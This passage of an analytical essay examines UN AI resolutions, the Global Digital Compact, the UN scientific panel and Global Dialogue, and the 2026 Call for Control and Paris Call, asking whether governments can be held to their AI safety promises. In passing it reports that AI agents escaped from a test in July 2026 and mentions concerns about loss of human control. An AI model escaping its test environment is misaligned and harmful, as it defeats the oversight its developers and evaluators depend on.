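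A state that joins a consensus without speaking may still have reservations, as Mexico did in March 2024. Its delegate asked to explain her country's position after the AI resolution passed, but the president ruled that she had asked too late. Mexico's ambassador sent the undelivered speech to the UN the next day (Vasconcelos (2024), in *Carta de fecha 22 de marzo de 2024 dirigida al Secretario General*). He wrote that Mexico had joined the consensus but regretted that the text was not stronger on human rights or more explicit about international law.

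Sponsorship is a better sign of support, since a government has to add its name to the draft. Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea did not sponsor the March resolution, although none of them blocked it. But sponsorship can also mislead. Afghanistan and Myanmar are both listed as sponsors, but their UN seats belonged to diplomats from governments that the Taliban and the Burmese army had overthrown in 2021, so the people running those countries had promised nothing.

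| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 | Global Digital Compact (AI part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 | 22 September 2024 |
| Led by | United States | China | Sweden and Zambia, which chaired the talks |
| Sponsors | 123 | More than 140 | None, as the Assembly's president submitted it |
| Typical verbs | "Encourages", "calls upon", "resolves" | "Encourages", "calls upon", "resolves" | "We will", "we commit" |
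| Easiest sentence to break | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Provide a "non-discriminatory business environment" | Set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue |

### The American resolution

The United States circulated its draft on 11 March with 54 other countries, and China was among those that joined over the next ten days. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that the text built on several earlier initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration. She said that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", but her examples were deepfakes, biased algorithms and disruption to jobs.

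The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), does not mention Bletchley. The closest it comes to the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophe is a phrase about accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, Munoz Tellez (2024) said that the text covered some of the risks, "though not sufficiently".

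Most of the safety content is in one paragraph with 17 items. The Assembly "encourages" states, "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities, to promote safe AI in ways that include "encouraging effective measures" to test systems and reduce their risks before deployment. This asks governments only to encourage testing, which a minister could do in a speech. The Assembly used the firmer-sounding "resolves" for the aim of bridging the digital divide between rich and poor countries, but set no sum, date or measure of success.

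### The call to stop using some systems

The exception is a sentence in the fifth paragraph, where the Assembly calls on all member states to "refrain from or cease the use" of any AI system that nobody could run without breaking international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. For governments, this call is not qualified by "where appropriate" or by an exception for national priorities. It is specific enough for a reader to describe conduct that would contradict it, unlike anything the New Delhi declaration says about safety.

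The wording on systems that are impossible to use lawfully is still easy to evade, because very few systems fit that description. Police can use face recognition to follow dissidents, but they can also use it to find a missing child, so a government could blame a particular use rather than the system. Software built to score citizens by their political loyalty would be much harder to defend. The wording on "undue risks" covers more systems, but it implies that some risks are acceptable, and the Assembly did not appoint anyone to decide which.

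China sponsored the resolution. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang were using a data system to pick out people for investigation, often for lawful behaviour. A critic could quote the resolution's fifth paragraph and ask why the government had not switched the system off. Chinese officials would probably reply that it lawfully prevents terrorism. That reply would use the norm's terms, but there is no committee or scheduled meeting at which they would have to give it.

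Critics could make better use of the sentence by citing it alongside a binding treaty, as Charter 77 did when it cited both the UN covenants and the Helsinki promises. This would work against the many states that have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but less well against China, which has signed but not ratified it.

The request offers little help with frontier AI because the Assembly asked governments only to stop using systems that pose undue risks to human rights. A critic might argue that a model capable of helping terrorists make a biological weapon poses such a risk to the right to life, but the Assembly did not ask governments to stop companies from training, selling or releasing such a model.

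Military systems are a further gap, because the resolution defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as systems "in the non-military domain". Read literally, this definition might not limit the fifth paragraph, which refers simply to "artificial intelligence systems", but governments clearly understood the whole text to be about civilian uses. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar y sus implicaciones* (2024), which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. Unlike the first resolution, it went to a vote, and Russia and North Korea voted against it.

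### The Chinese resolution

China's draft, published on 25 June 2024, began with 28 sponsors, nearly all of them developing countries. Only four of them, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia, had also been among the first sponsors of the American draft. By the time the Assembly adopted the Chinese text on 1 July, the United States, Britain, most of the EU, Russia and Belarus had joined as sponsors. Iran had sponsored it from the start. India, which had sponsored the American resolution, is not on the General Assembly's list of sponsors for the Chinese one.

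The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) aims to help poorer countries build and use AI. The Assembly encourages richer states to offer training, research partnerships and technology, but again sets no amounts or dates for this help. It states that the text "does not touch" military AI. The only instruction with a deadline is to the UN Secretary-General, who was to report on developing countries' difficulties at the session starting in September 2025.

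In this resolution, the Assembly says little about safety beyond stating that AI systems should be safe and that their misuse "could pose potential risks and challenges", which is milder than the American text's list of specific harms. It repeats that governments must respect human rights but leaves out the call to stop using systems that violate them.

### The Global Digital Compact

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation that the Assembly adopted at a summit in September 2024. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last minute to stress non-interference in domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. Delegates then adopted the Pact without a vote, which suggested consensus even though seven states had shown their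 dissatisfaction minutes earlier.

The Compact's wording is stronger than that of the two resolutions because governments speak for themselves. In *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, they list promoting "robust human oversight" of AI among their aims and say they "will implement" the Compact in their own countries. The same sentence allows for "different national realities" and respects "national policies and priorities", so a government accused of weak oversight could cite its own policy as the reason.

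The precise promises concern the UN itself. Governments promised to set up the panel and the dialogue, and asked the Assembly's president to appoint one diplomat from a developed country and one from a developing country to negotiate the terms. The Assembly kept this promise in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Governments also promised a high-level review of the Compact at the session that begins in September 2027.

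### Why rivals sponsored each other's texts

Neither resolution threatened anything the other power was doing. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that both countries were determined to be key players in shaping AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the resolutions complementary and thanked the Americans for their "positive role". Opposing either resolution would have meant arguing against safe AI or against help for poor countries, in front of the governments whose support both powers wanted.

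Each side also used the wording to protect its interests. Both texts refer to transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", which Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly the United States "understands [...] to mean a voluntary basis". American export controls on advanced chips could therefore continue. China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the text it got supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in development cooperation, which was easier for the United States to accept.

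Developing countries wanted money, computing power, skills and a say in the rules. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the G77, their main negotiating group, joined China in insisting that governments lead the talks on the Compact and that all of them take part equally. The group largely got the participation it wanted, since the panel and the dialogue are open to countries that no summit host had invited. It got much less of what it wanted on funding, since the Compact only asks the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options".

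### Concessions or bids for leadership

Supporting the three texts required little of states, so they meet that condition for a tactical concession. They do not meet the condition of pressure on safety, because no campaign was accusing the United States of blocking a UN resolution on AI, and American diplomats wrote the first one. Bloomberg (2024) described the Chinese resolution as part of a "tug of war" for AI supremacy and as "largely symbolic". Later events fit that description. According to Natorski, the United States and China set up rival "groups of friends" to carry on the work, one led by the United States and Morocco with about 70 countries, the other by China and Zambia with about 80. Each wanted to lead a discussion it had chosen, as Britain did at Bletchley.

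Technology transfer is a partial exception. Developing countries had pressed rich ones to share technology for decades before the AI resolutions. The United States responded with a promise that required little of it and stated publicly that it accepted no duty, so this case comes close to meeting all three conditions. I would not rest much on it, partly because diplomats routinely copy the phrase "mutually agreed terms" from one UN resolution to the next.

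A bid for leadership can still trap a government, but only while that government wants to lead. The American bid lasted less than a year. The stated purpose of resolution 78/265 was to use AI to speed up progress on the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development goals. In March 2025 an American diplomat told the Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" that agenda. The new administration did not have to withdraw from the resolution to do this, just as it did not have to withdraw from the Bletchley Declaration.

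### The first government to quote one against another

Fu used the Chinese resolution against the United States, one of its sponsors, within hours of its adoption on 1 July 2024. On 21 June, the US Treasury had proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that China firmly opposed these measures and did not think they fostered an inclusive business environment. He was echoing the resolution's sixth paragraph, in which the Assembly calls for a business environment that is "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory".

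The United States had used almost the same wording in its own resolution in March, although there the Assembly only recognised a need to work together towards such an environment. So Fu could have cited the US resolution against the United States. A rule aimed at investment in one country is also fairly easy to call discriminatory.

Fu's complaint had no effect on the restrictions. The Treasury issued its final rule in October 2024, and the restrictions took effect the following January. The episode reached the second of the four steps of entrapment. Because the dispute was about trade, it gives no evidence that citing a UN text can make a government keep a promise on safety. China had sponsored the resolution partly to get a phrase of this kind, so Fu's complaint was closer to ordinary diplomatic bargaining than to what the Moscow Helsinki Group did.

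The call to stop using abusive systems is a better test, because campaigners have more reason to quote it. In ARTICLE 19's *AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, civil society groups welcomed the American resolution and said that people far from the UN benefit when states clarify how human rights law applies to AI. It remains an open question whether a court, a UN official or a campaign has since cited the call against a particular government.

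## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue as places to question states

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the nearest equivalent in AI to the Helsinki review meetings. It is a yearly UN conference that first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments created both the Dialogue and a scientific panel, as they had promised in the Global Digital Compact. Every UN member can attend, and the next session is scheduled. But delegates meet to exchange views, and no rule requires governments to explain what they have done about their earlier promises.

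### What the Assembly created

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

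The panel's main job is to write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, based on existing research. Its members present the report at the Dialogue, and its two co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly asked for a report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do. The resolution gives the panel no power to inspect companies, demand data from them or judge whether a government has kept a promise.

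This limit may matter less than it seems. The M85 study did not need to include recommendations for Britain, because campaigners could use its findings. If the panel reported how many frontier models had gone on sale without outside testing, critics could compare that number with what governments had promised.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside another UN meeting. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attend. The Assembly described it as a platform to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned", and listed seven topics, including safe AI, human rights and human oversight. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main themes and write a summary. The Assembly did not ask governments to report on their own conduct, nor did it give delegates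 a procedure for examining the conduct of other governments. It also limited both the Dialogue and the scientific panel to civilian AI and told the UN to support them from existing budgets.

### Consensus in August, a vote in February

The United States let the resolution on the AI bodies pass without asking for a vote, although it was evidently willing to oppose a text alone that day. On the same morning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it.

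They did ask for one on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate as calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

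The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about its Russian member, who it said helped to run a state-owned bank.

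The charge of overreach is odd if it refers to the two bodies' current powers, because the panel may only summarise research and the Dialogue is only a place for discussion. American officials may have been thinking of what the bodies could become. A government that expects a forum to gain powers of review has a reason to oppose it early, before other states get used to asking questions there.

The American vote was also close to a reversal of the country's earlier position. Biden's government had joined in promising the panel in September 2024, and Trump's had let the Assembly create it in August 2025. The American delegate left herself some room by objecting to the panel "as currently constituted", but someone could still have asked what had changed in less than six months. The speakers for Mexico and the G77 said they regretted that the United States had called a vote. The United Nations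 account of the meeting does not record anyone reminding the Americans that they had joined the consensus. A reminder would hardly have changed their vote, but it would have been easy to give, and the vote clearly conflicted with a text their government had recently accepted.

### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that the delegations included more than 60 ministers. Ambassador Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, said at the opening that the aim was to understand the differences between governments better, not to eliminate them.

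António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was more demanding. In his speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to verify risks. His most specific requests were for companies to test any system that children can reach, stop their models from producing sexual images of children, and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems. He did not ask governments what had become of their earlier promises. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

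The scientific panel presented a preliminary report that its members had completed in three months. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported their warning that safeguards were failing to keep pace with what AI can do. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the International AI Safety Report. In an interview republished in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), he said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the UN could provide the multilateral solution that AI needs and asked, "will its Member States move?"

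A delegate could have followed this up, since 28 governments had said at Bletchley that understanding the risks, and knowing how to act on them, was "especially urgent", and nearly three years later the UN's own experts were telling them that safeguards had fallen behind. But the format did not encourage such questions. According to a United Nations transcript, the thematic sessions began with a panel discussion, followed by remarks from speakers who had signed up in advance. For the closing day, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* invited speakers to share national perspectives and best practices. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had called for an "action-orientated" process.

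Three legal scholars later questioned, in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), whether the delegations had enough in common for a dialogue. They write that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and compare what the delegations said. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China did not mention human rights, although the Assembly had put them at the centre of its first AI resolution two years earlier. These delegations broke no promise by leaving human rights out, but nobody had a turn to ask them why they did.

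### The campaigners who quoted the 2024 resolution

Campaign groups came closer to holding governments to their words. On 31 July five civil society coalitions published the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked the co-chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, and argued that the Assembly had already "explicitly stated" this in its resolution of March 2024. Their examples of such systems include mass surveillance using facial or other biometric data, social scoring, and systems that meaningfully help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

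The coalitions were citing the fifth paragraph of that resolution, which calls for an end to the use of some systems. They overstated it, much as ControlAI overstated the Bletchley Declaration, because the Assembly had not asked states to ban such systems and had named none of the coalitions' examples. A government that disliked the proposal could quote the paragraph in reply.

The coalitions also addressed "Member States" in general and named no government that runs a social scoring system or a biometric surveillance network, so no government had to reply. The Moscow Helsinki Group, by contrast, named prisoners, and British campaigners named the M85. The coalitions therefore took only part of the second step of entrapment, in which critics cite a promise and say it has not been kept. Still, they did try to use a UN text on AI as the spiral model describes, and they did so within four weeks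 of the Dialogue, which suggests that a scheduled meeting prompts people to look up old promises.

The co-chairs finished their 18-page summary on 8 September. They observed four areas of emerging agreement, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and help.
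- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would dispute these four points, and none of them is about whether governments have kept their promises. The co-chairs also acknowledged continuing disagreement over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

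### How the UN questions governments about human rights

The UN already has procedures for making governments answer for their conduct. The broadest is the Universal Periodic Review, which the Human Rights Council has run since 2008 and which covers every UN member about once every four and a half years. The government under review submits a report on its own record, and the UN human rights office adds summaries of findings by UN bodies and submissions from campaign groups. Diplomats from any other state can then ask questions and make recommendations in a public session of three and a half hours. The government has to say which recommendations it supports and which it "notes", meaning it does not accept them. At its next review, other governments can ask what it did about the recommendations it supported.

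The review therefore produces new promises as well as checking old ones. A state may have endorsed only a general principle, but once it supports a recommendation to close a particular prison, critics can quote a much more specific commitment. The promises under review need not be legally binding, because the Council's rules let governments question one another about the Universal Declaration and voluntary pledges as well as the treaties each has ratified.

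Treaty committees work differently because independent experts ask the questions. The ten members of the Committee against Torture, for example, study a government's report and rival accounts from campaigners, question the government's officials in public and publish their conclusions about that country. They can do this only with states that have joined the treaty.

| | Global Dialogue | Universal Periodic Review | Treaty committees |
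|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to answer | Nobody | Every UN member in turn | States that joined the treaty |
| Standard | None fixed | Universal Declaration, ratified treaties, voluntary pledges | The treaty |
| Report by the government | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who asks | Nobody in particular | Other governments | Independent experts |
| What remains afterwards | A summary by the co-chairs | Recommendations, with the government's reply to each | Published conclusions on each country |

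Both procedures have serious weaknesses. In the periodic review, friendly governments often use their time to praise one another or to make recommendations that are very easy to meet, such as that a state "continue its efforts". Many states submit their treaty reports years late. Nobody can make a government attend, and the United States stayed away from its own periodic review in November 2025.

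The civil society coalitions want governments to account for their AI policies in the periodic review, and delegates can already raise the subject there. A diplomat could ask China about police data systems in Xinjiang, for example. The review is less suited to frontier AI, since a model that might help someone build a weapon does not fit easily among complaints about prisons and courts. It is also very slow by the standards of AI, as a country reviewed in the month of the Bletchley summit would not be reviewed again until 2028.

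### Turning the Dialogue into a review

The Dialogue would need a common list of promises before anyone could ask every government the same question. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and the Costa Rican science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the safety theme in Geneva, suggest a possible source for it. They want the UN to build a "common reference baseline" from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the companies' commitments at Seoul.

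This would save years of drafting, but the texts apply to different parties. The G7 code is for developers, and companies made the Seoul commitments, so a government could be asked only what it does to make its companies comply. Many developing countries had no part in either text. The easiest list to agree on would contain only what all UN members have already accepted in the Compact and the Assembly's resolutions. It would omit the most useful promise governments made at Seoul, which was to work on thresholds for severe risk.

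National reports would come next. Each government could write a few pages answering the same short questions, such as whether its law requires outside testing before a model's release and who can order a company to stop. Reporting could begin voluntarily, as it did for the UN's development goals, on which governments have presented voluntary progress reviews since 2016. Governments tend to describe their own records favourably in these reviews, so parallel reports from campaigners would matter, as they do in the treaty committees.

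Someone would then have to question a named government, and the Dialogue has very little time for this. Two six-hour days of meetings would give it twelve hours. If each country received the three and a half hours it gets in the periodic review, the Dialogue could examine three countries a year and would take about 64 years to cover all 193. If it examined every country every year, each would have less than four minutes.

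Governments could solve this by giving the task to a smaller body that meets more often, or by concentrating on the countries that matter most. Tammsaar told UN News that frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries, the United States and China. Examining only those two would take seven hours, but it would end the equal treatment that attracts members to the forum, and the United States would almost certainly refuse.

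Keeping a record of the answers is the easiest addition, because the UN already publishes many of the statements and scholars have compared them on EJIL: Talk!. The UN would have to arrange them by country and promise and keep them from year to year, so that a delegate in 2028 could read out what a minister said in 2027.

The co-chairs choose the themes, so they need no new mandate to invite willing governments to report on what they have done since the Compact. Compulsory reports and questions would need a decision by the Assembly.

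### Türk's call for red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a stricter proposal on 7 September 2026, at the opening of a Human Rights Council session. He called on governments to agree "red lines" for AI and establish independent verification of its safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). He addressed the call for common limits to governments that host AI companies and those involved in their supply chains. He also said he would write to the companies to urge them to take immediate steps within their control.

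Red lines would provide a standard clear enough for critics to identify a breach, which most of the AI texts lack. With independent verification, critics would not have to depend on a government's account of itself, as they do with national reports. By addressing the countries that host companies or supply them, Türk avoided the problem of fitting 193 states into two days.

Türk's office supports both the periodic review and the treaty committees, so it has experience questioning governments, but it cannot set limits itself. The Security Council, which also discussed AI that September, could in principle impose duties on every state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Türk can publicise a breach once a limit exists. Until then he is asking governments for a new promise, which they have less reason to make the more they would lose from it.

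### Whether a calendar is enough

A forum without review may do harm as well as achieve too little. Ministers can go to Geneva, repeat that AI should be safe and inclusive, and receive credit for taking part. Hathaway's account of human rights treaties suggests that such credit can relieve the pressure for real change. European governments also eased pressure on China in the 1990s, when they accepted private human rights talks and stopped sponsoring critical resolutions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) is broadly sympathetic to the Dialogue but argues that the inclusiveness that gives it legitimacy also makes it hard for members to get beyond the "lowest common denominator".

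Defenders can reply that states can be questioned only if there is a meeting for it, and that few forums on AI are open to everyone. Only 27 countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement at Seoul, and hosts decided whom to invite. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as the first co-chairs reflected an effort to move attention away from the Western governments that usually dominate such events. A government that helped write a standard also finds it harder to dismiss that standard as a foreign imposition.

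UN history gives some reason for patience, because a UN body can gain powers it initially lacked. In 1947 the UN's first Commission on Human Rights declared that it had no power to act on complaints against governments. Twenty years later, members authorised it to examine gross violations, mainly because a large group of newly independent states wanted to confront South Africa over apartheid. The Dialogue has no comparable group of governments yet, and campaigners complained that they had few chances to engage governments directly in Geneva.

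Support for the forum has also become harder to interpret. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance over objections from the United States and the EU. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had written the draft, which backed the work of the panel and the Dialogue, as РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reported. The EU had welcomed both bodies when the Assembly created them in August 2025, so its opposition may have had more to do with Russia's text than with the forum.

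Only the Dialogue's next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is assured. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact that September. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, which hosted the summit where ministers promised to work on risk thresholds. They could put that overdue promise on the New York agenda under their existing powers.

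## The Call for Control and the Paris Call of autumn 2026

Two months after the first Global Dialogue, smaller groups of governments began issuing their own texts. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Both contain far more on safety than the New Delhi declaration of that February, which could mean that earlier promises had begun to have an effect. But AI agents had escaped from a test in July, and that may have alarmed governments enough to explain both texts.

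### What Norway and Finland asked for

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call for Control. In the text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
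- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request, for mandatory testing, is the most demanding, but the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise to pass laws that would compel the testing. Critics could more easily hold the signatories to the second request, because they are governments themselves. In a year, a critic could ask how many incident reports each government had shared. The third is only a commitment to explore an idea, and it depends on thresholds that governments still have not agreed on.

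Journalists noticed the weakness at once. In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) report that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He more or less conceded the point, saying that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic means they had because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

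His answer shows why the Call is a poor example of a tactical concession. Norway and Finland have no frontier company to protect, so they were applying pressure rather than yielding to it, like the outside governments in the boomerang pattern. The United Arab Emirates is in a more awkward position because its foreign minister signed a request for transparent safety protocols, yet in 2025 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

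Norway has followed up. Its government was working on a new AI safety strategy in October, according to Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026). Micaelsen has since announced that frontier safety will be Norway's main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, as Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reported. Norway did not have to be trapped into this, since it had started the campaign. But it has given critics a useful standard with the line "Principles without implementation are decoration," from the Government of Norway's speech *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*.

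### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the launch, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

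Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-source platform Hugging Face briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

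The American and Chinese governments took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, that rapid progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer international cooperation and equal weight for development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described China's position as a call for shared global governance.

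Neither government had moved. Kratsios had rejected global governance in New Delhi in almost the same words, and Fu's speech was in line with the initiative President Xi launched in 2023. China's absence from both autumn texts is harder to explain than the American one, since it says it wants common rules. It may object to small groups of states writing them, as it has before, or it may not want outside evaluators inside Chinese companies. Both explanations are guesses. (The two powers did agree separately on a narrow arrangement for AI incidents.)

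Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI but said that each state should decide how. This is evasion by reinterpretation, as Schimmelfennig describes it.

### What governments and companies promised in Paris

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The resulting declaration, published in full by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains promises by governments, by companies and by both.

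| Who promised | Main promise | How a critic could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without retaliation | Ask which office receives reports and which law protects the sender |
| Governments | Recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage | Hardly at all, since recognising a need requires no law |
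| Companies | Disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Look for the document when a model comes out |
| Companies | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | With difficulty, since companies can judge what is appropriate |
| Companies | Have mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use | Ask an independent evaluator to test the mechanism |
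| Both | Ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Ask whether the country has such standards |
| Both | Publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format | Look for the results |
| Both | Share information about serious incidents | After the next incident, ask who knew and when |

The promise on whistleblowers is probably the clearest commitment governments have made about their own conduct in any AI safety declaration. It may add little in France, Finland and the Netherlands, because EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Britain has no regulator for frontier AI, so it would first have to decide who receives the reports. Many of the employees who know most work in the United States, where foreign reporting channels may be of limited use to them.

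The shutdown promise is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It covers unreleased models, which matters because the agents escaped during a test in July. However, the companies did not say what danger would oblige them to use the shutdown mechanism, whereas at Seoul they had tied their pledge to stop development to risk thresholds.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. The article adds that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. In September 2025, CeSIA had helped to organise an appeal in which more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree "red lines" by the end of 2026. *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (MLex, 2025) reports that they wanted these to build on and enforce existing frameworks and companies'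 voluntary commitments. The Paris signatories did not set any red lines, with seven weeks left before the appeal's deadline.

CeSIA's criticism is fair, but the Helsinki Final Act had no penalties either. Unlike the Helsinki governments, the Paris signatories set no date for reporting on their promises, which may matter more than the lack of penalties.

Britain endorsed independent evaluation in Paris four weeks before its business secretary argued against making it a legal requirement. Ministers can defend this by saying that they promised compliance with whatever standards the authorities recognise, which may be voluntary.

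### Who signed and who stayed away

Press counts of signatories differ from the official lists for both texts. The Finnish president's office listed 22 leaders from 20 countries on the day the Call for Control came out, while Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. For the Paris Call, the Dutch government's list of 10 November includes nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Stanciuc's count of six leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Her article also lists ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, which is not among the nine companies on the Dutch list.

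The United States and China signed neither text, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions. Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, did not sign the Paris Call either. They do accept some voluntary commitments, since both had signed President Trump's White House accord on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call, which suggests that Washington did not forbid American companies to do so.

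Of the 24 countries that signed at least one of the two texts, only five signed both: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission had endorsed the Call for Control but are not on the Paris list. Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris Call.

### Earlier promises or the July incidents

The spiral model would treat these texts as a later turn of the spiral, in which critics and sympathetic governments use old promises to obtain firmer ones. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) provides some support for this. It states that earlier efforts "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation", and it names the companies' Seoul commitments, the Call for Control, the Security Council meeting and two G7 initiatives, but does not mention Bletchley.

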